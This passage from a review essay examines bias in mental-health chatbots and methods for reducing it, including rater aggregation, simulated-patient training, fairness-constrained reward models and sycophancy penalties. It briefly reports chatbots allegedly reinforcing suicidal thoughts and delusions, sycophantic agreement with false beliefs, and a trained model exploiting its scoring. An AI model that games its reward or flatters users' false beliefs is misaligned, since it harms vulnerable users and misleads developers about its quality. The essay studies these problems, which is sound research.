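The most serious reports about chatbots and mental health largely concern failures other than bias. Lawsuits accuse chatbots of reinforcing suicidal thoughts in people who later died, and news stories describe users whose delusions began or grew worse during conversations. The scoping review treats these as individual reports and unproven allegations, which can't establish what caused a death or how often such cases occur.

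News reports are also a poor basis for estimating risk. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles that covered only 36 cases, so counting articles would exaggerate the number of people involved. Chung and colleagues (2026) conclude that systematic research and formal safety monitoring are needed to find out whether the harms in media reports match real clinical risks.

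According to the scoping review, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate includes distressed users whether or not ChatGPT caused their distress.

In these cases, the chatbot is usually accused of agreeing with a dangerous belief or failing to respond to a crisis. It could do either without stereotyping the user's group. Bias could still contribute to a death if, for instance, a chatbot took suicidal thoughts less seriously in some users than in others. Goel and colleagues found little sign of this, but they tested single posts, and these cases often involve long conversations. If investigators had a full transcript and the same version of the model, they could rerun the conversation with a different stated group and see whether the replies became safer.

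## What reduces the bias, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias at every stage, from choosing raters to writing the finished chatbot's instructions. Several remedies reduce bias on at least one test, but none removes it. Most of the experiments used small models and had little to do with psychological advice. The most direct evidence on distress attribution is for the cheapest remedy, giving the chatbot better instructions.

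### Raters and their disagreements

Hiring a wider range of raters may change little if the developer averages their scores. Suppose 80% of raters give the reply about rejection 4 out of 5, and the other 20%, who are tired of such replies, give it 1. Everyone gives the plain reply about the shifts a 3. The reply about rejection wins, with an average of 3.4 against 3. The critics would have to make up more than a third of the pool to change the result, which is unlikely if most of them are gay and the pool mirrors the population.

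A developer could instead train the reward model to predict each group's score separately and rank answers by their lowest group score. The plain reply would then win by 3 to 1. But this requires sensitive information about raters and more ratings for each answer, and it lets a small group block an answer that most people like. It also treats each group as if its members agreed, but the autistic adults interviewed about chatbots' advice disagreed with each other.

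Clinicians are an obvious choice to rate psychological advice, but their time is expensive. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, used experts mainly to decide what makes a good answer. They worked with specialists in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles, such as empathy, relevance to the client's own situation and support for the client's autonomy. GPT-4o then scored models' replies to more than 26,000 messages from clients. The preference data consisted of pairs of replies whose average scores differed by at least one point.

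Two psychotherapists checked 200 of these pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's choices 88.5% of the time on average. They agreed with each other on 87%, far more than one might expect given how psychiatrists rated 360 answers. But the pairs didn't include close calls, where experts are most likely to differ.

After this training, a small Llama 3 model beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, up from 29%, or in 77% when its replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, but the psychotherapists also preferred the trained model overall. Without a length limit, the trained model wrote longer and less clear replies. In some training runs, performance rose and then fell, a sign that the model was learning to exploit the scoring.

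None of these evaluations compared demographic groups, so they can't show whether the model stereotypes clients less. The principle about relevance should penalize an invented cause, but GPT-4o judged relevance. One published example also shows the limits of rewarding a good counselling style. A client described fears of being poisoned and suspected something worse than anxiety. The preferred reply was warm and asked good questions, but neither it nor GPT-4o's reply suggested a psychiatric assessment.

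*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) examines a similar trade-off in motivational interviewing, a method in which counsellors help clients find their own reasons to change. It uses DPO to train models to respond when a client argues against changing. The rejected answers can be ones that give in to the client, ones that confront the client, or both. It reports that this training can make a model more attuned to the client but less persistent about the goal. Such a model might be pleasant to talk to for the man who cries in his car before work and thinks men should deal with such things themselves, but it might never return to the subject of getting help.

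Another way to save clinicians' time is to ask them only about difficult cases. *MentalHospital* (2026) does this to train an AI evaluator of psychiatric consultations. When the evaluator has low confidence in its assessments, clinicians see the consultation and choose among several candidate assessments, and their choices become preference data. However, this method would miss a stereotype that the evaluator applies with confidence.

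### Practising on simulated patients

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) replaced raters with simulated patients and an AI grader. They used GRPO to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview. A second model played the patients, who revealed important facts only if the interviewer earned their trust or asked the right question. A third model graded each interview on a clinical rubric and deducted points for errors such as settling on a diagnosis too early. That penalty is relevant to bias because a stereotype is often a premature explanation.

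Thirty-two psychiatrists tested the trained model against the original by acting as patients in 60 scenarios, talking to both models in each. Other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They scored the trained model higher in 46 scenarios and judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of all scenarios, compared with 33% for the original.

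The model's median number of turns per interview rose from 8 to 60. The trained model also recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 47% of cases. In a separate test with simulated patients who often hid a crisis, it treated cases as less urgent than they were 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%.

The AI grader also seems a poor substitute for psychiatrists in judging individual cases. It preferred the trained model's transcript in 55 of the 60 scenarios, and it agreed with the psychiatrists about which transcript was better in 41, no more often than expected by chance. Psychiatrists checked the test scenarios, but an AI model wrote the diagnoses and treatments in the 48,243 psychiatric training cases, and no clinician reviewed them individually. If those cases linked certain groups with certain illnesses, the trained model could learn the same links. The main results don't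 compare patients from different groups, but each simulated patient has a full profile, so researchers could rerun the scenarios with only the group changed.

### Fairness constraints on the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) changes how the reward model learns from existing ratings. Ordinary training raises the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose this probability averages 75% for men's choices and 65% for women's. The new method adds a penalty for the 10-point gap and increases the penalty's weight while the gap persists.

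They tried three versions of the constraint:

- Demographic parity requires the average probability to be similar for every group.
- Equalised odds requires this separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness, as they define it, requires similar averages among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite its name, it doesn't involve changing a person's stated group and comparing the results.

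The table shows bias scores on BBQ questions that the text doesn't answer. A score nearer zero means less stereotyping. The reward models learned from PRISM, the dataset that links people's choices to their demographics.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
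| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy never fell by as much as 2 percentage points, and Phi-3 Mini became more accurate on the ambiguous questions. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM itself. Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a chatbot that is at least about as fair, but in the main tests the reward model only chose between ready-made answers.

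A more serious problem for psychological advice is that the constraints require the reward model to predict raters equally well across groups, even if the raters are prejudiced. Suppose raters prefer the reply about rejection when the user is gay and the plain reply when the user is straight. A reward model that gives the raters' preferred reply a probability of 70% in both cases satisfies all three constraints but still rewards the stereotype.

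### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction for sycophancy. Whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from its score. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of other answers)

Each answer has weight exp(βr), as in the reweighting formula, and a penalty that would be negative is set to zero. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 above the others, the penalty is 0.5 however strong the training is, and agreement stays at its original rate.

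When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. Agreeing answers might score like the stereotyped replies in the earlier example, with most below the other answers and a few unusually warm ones well above them. The developer would then need no penalty at β = 1 but a penalty of 0.43 at β = 4.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction prevents an increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but it doesn't reduce existing agreement. They haven't tested the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a similar penalty made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic.

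The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and training may exploit any mistakes it makes. Agreement is especially hard to detect in advice, where a reply can endorse a belief through its tone or by leaving something out. An AI judge did poorly at spotting replies that gently accepted a user's self-criticism. The developer must also know that the belief is false, but perhaps nobody knows whether a user's family really despises them.

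The same formula could apply to how a model explains a person's distress, but penalizing every mention of identity as a cause would also penalize the replies where that explanation is correct.

### Meta's matching methods

Demir and colleagues, who found that GRPO widened the differences between groups, also tried to prevent this during training. Their most successful method works on pairs of prompts that should get the same advice, such as a Black user and a White user who each ask how to save money:

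1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. A program swaps the demographic words in every answer, so that "As a Black entrepreneur" becomes "As a White entrepreneur". It leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone.
3. The reward model scores the answers written for the White user and the swapped answers from the Black user, both under the White user's prompt. It then does the same under the Black user's prompt.
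4. Training penalises the squared gap between the two average scores under each prompt. An answer tends to lose reward if it scores well only for its own group, and to gain reward if its swapped version also does well for the other group.

The method has to compare answers under the same prompt because the reward model scores every answer higher when the user is White. In the earlier example, the two kinds of answer score 0.09 apart under either prompt, which is the bonus for matching the user's group. Comparing each group's answers under its own prompt would give a gap of 0.24 instead. Training would then try to correct a difference that comes from the reward model's higher scores for any answer to a White user, not from the answers themselves.

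The team tested three simpler methods too, and each had its own typical failure.

| Method | What it compares or combines | Typical remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | The probabilities of the next word under both prompts | Short demographic phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward symmetrisation | Averages an answer's score with its swapped version's score | Whole paragraphs of needless comment about identity |
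| Reward expectation matching | The average scores of the two groups' answers, each under its own prompt | Different advice, or a focus on identity and diversity |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | The average scores of both sets of answers under the same prompt | Mostly needless comments and disclaimers |

Reward symmetrisation fails partly because an answer can have a high average score even when its scores for two groups differ widely. An answer that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other averages 6, so it ranks above an answer that scores 5 for both.

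After response matching, for instance, the model told a White user that race is irrelevant to saving. It directed a Black user to Black-led banks and churches and added statistics about Black savers. Some Black users might welcome these suggestions, but this one had only asked how to reach a savings goal.

All four methods made the model about as helpful as ordinary GRPO did, as measured by the reward model, and the AI judges gave the fourth method the highest marks for treating groups alike. But bias still grew under all four methods, only more slowly. Doubling the penalty's weight narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions further, but it lowered both helpfulness and the judges' marks.

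The word-swapping program also limits the method, because it handles only two races and two genders and can't change names or subtler clues. To extend it to gay users, developers would need rules for swapping "gay" and "straight", as well as references to partners, coming out and support groups.

### Instructions and questions

Instructions can change a chatbot's answers without retraining. Instructions that Goel and colleagues wrote with a clinician cut distress attribution to below 1%, though probably by making replies to people in crisis short and uniform. A fairer test for everyday advice would use an instruction about attribution itself, such as "Don't suggest a cause the user hasn't mentioned. If their identity might matter, ask." Goel and colleagues recommend asking for clarification, but their audit covered only one reply to each post, so it couldn't show whether users answer such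 questions or whether the next reply is any better.

Questions also take time. The psychiatrists who played patients had interviews several times as long with the trained model, and a tired person who wants help with their shifts may give up much sooner than they did. One open question, such as "Is there anything about your situation that makes this harder?", would add little time. A chatbot could ask it of everyone, so a straight user and a gay user would have the same chance to explain.

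### When identity should change the answer

A chatbot that ignored identity altogether would never wrongly blame a person's problems on it, but it would also miss discrimination, pregnancy, faith and immigration status when they matter. The same disclosure can be irrelevant to one problem and important to another.

| The user says | Probably irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm an immigrant" | They argue with their partner about housework | Their visa depends on the employer who keeps adding shifts |
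| "I'm pregnant" | They forgot a friend's birthday and feel guilty | They want to stop taking an antidepressant |
| "I'm Muslim" | They dread giving a presentation | They sleep badly while fasting for Ramadan |
| "I'm gay" | They have too many shifts | Their manager makes jokes about gay people |

The usual advice to talk to the manager about the workload could be risky for the immigrant with the visa. A chatbot trained to give every user the same answer might still give that advice.

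Most fairness tests would not detect this failure. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 tests for language models and found that 32 count any difference in how a model treats groups as bias. They built eight sets of questions to measure both whether models treat groups the same when they should, which is half of the questions, and whether they distinguish between groups when they should, which is the other half. One question is about a shop that bans hats. Under US law, the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but might have to accommodate a hijab.

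A test of ten models showed that some ways of reducing bias can backfire. For example, prompting a model to correct its own prejudice could make it deny real differences, even when the facts were clear.

Meta's experiment showed a milder version of this drawback. When Demir and colleagues added prompts where identity should matter, they applied the matching penalty only to the pairs that should get the same answer. AI judges rated the model as still using identity well where it was relevant. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, it got fewer right than the model trained with ordinary GRPO. The gap in yes-or-no decisions also grew as much with the penalty as without it.

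#### Who decides when identity matters?

This kind of training needs a label for every pair of prompts, indicating whether the two should get the same answer. Meta's researchers wrote a labeling policy with domain experts, and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it. Under the policy, identity is relevant if, for example, it changes a health or risk assessment or the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The model labeled 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different ones. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable.

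Wang and colleagues separate labels that depend on facts from those that depend on values, because people can check the answer to a question about the law but may reasonably disagree about what is fair. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) gives the example of whether colleges should make a conscious effort to hire more Black teachers, more White teachers or neither. It argues that the answer should favour an underrepresented group and otherwise treat the groups equally. Someone who thinks hiring should always ignore race would choose the same label whether or not a group is underrepresented.

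This dispute also arises in psychological advice. Discrimination raises the risk of mental illness and suicide in marginalised groups, so the rule about risk assessments could make "I'm gay" relevant to almost any message about distress. By the standard that Goel and colleagues use, a group's higher average risk doesn't explain why a particular user is unhappy. As a compromise, the chatbot could let identity affect how carefully it checks for risk, but not what it assumes to be the cause. It would still ask some users about suicide more often than others because of their identity.

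Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are contestable and plan to release the prompt pairs without their evaluation rubrics or dataset splits. Borderline labels may matter less than one would fear. On the pairs where either approach is acceptable, the models trained with matching scored higher than those trained with ordinary GRPO, whether the judges looked for equal treatment or good use of identity. However, the judges' individual marks were noisy.

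A fixed label also works better for a single prompt than for a conversation. A user who writes "I'm an immigrant, and my manager keeps adding shifts" might reasonably get the same first reply as someone who describes the problem without mentioning immigration. But if the user then says that the employer sponsors their visa, the advice should change.
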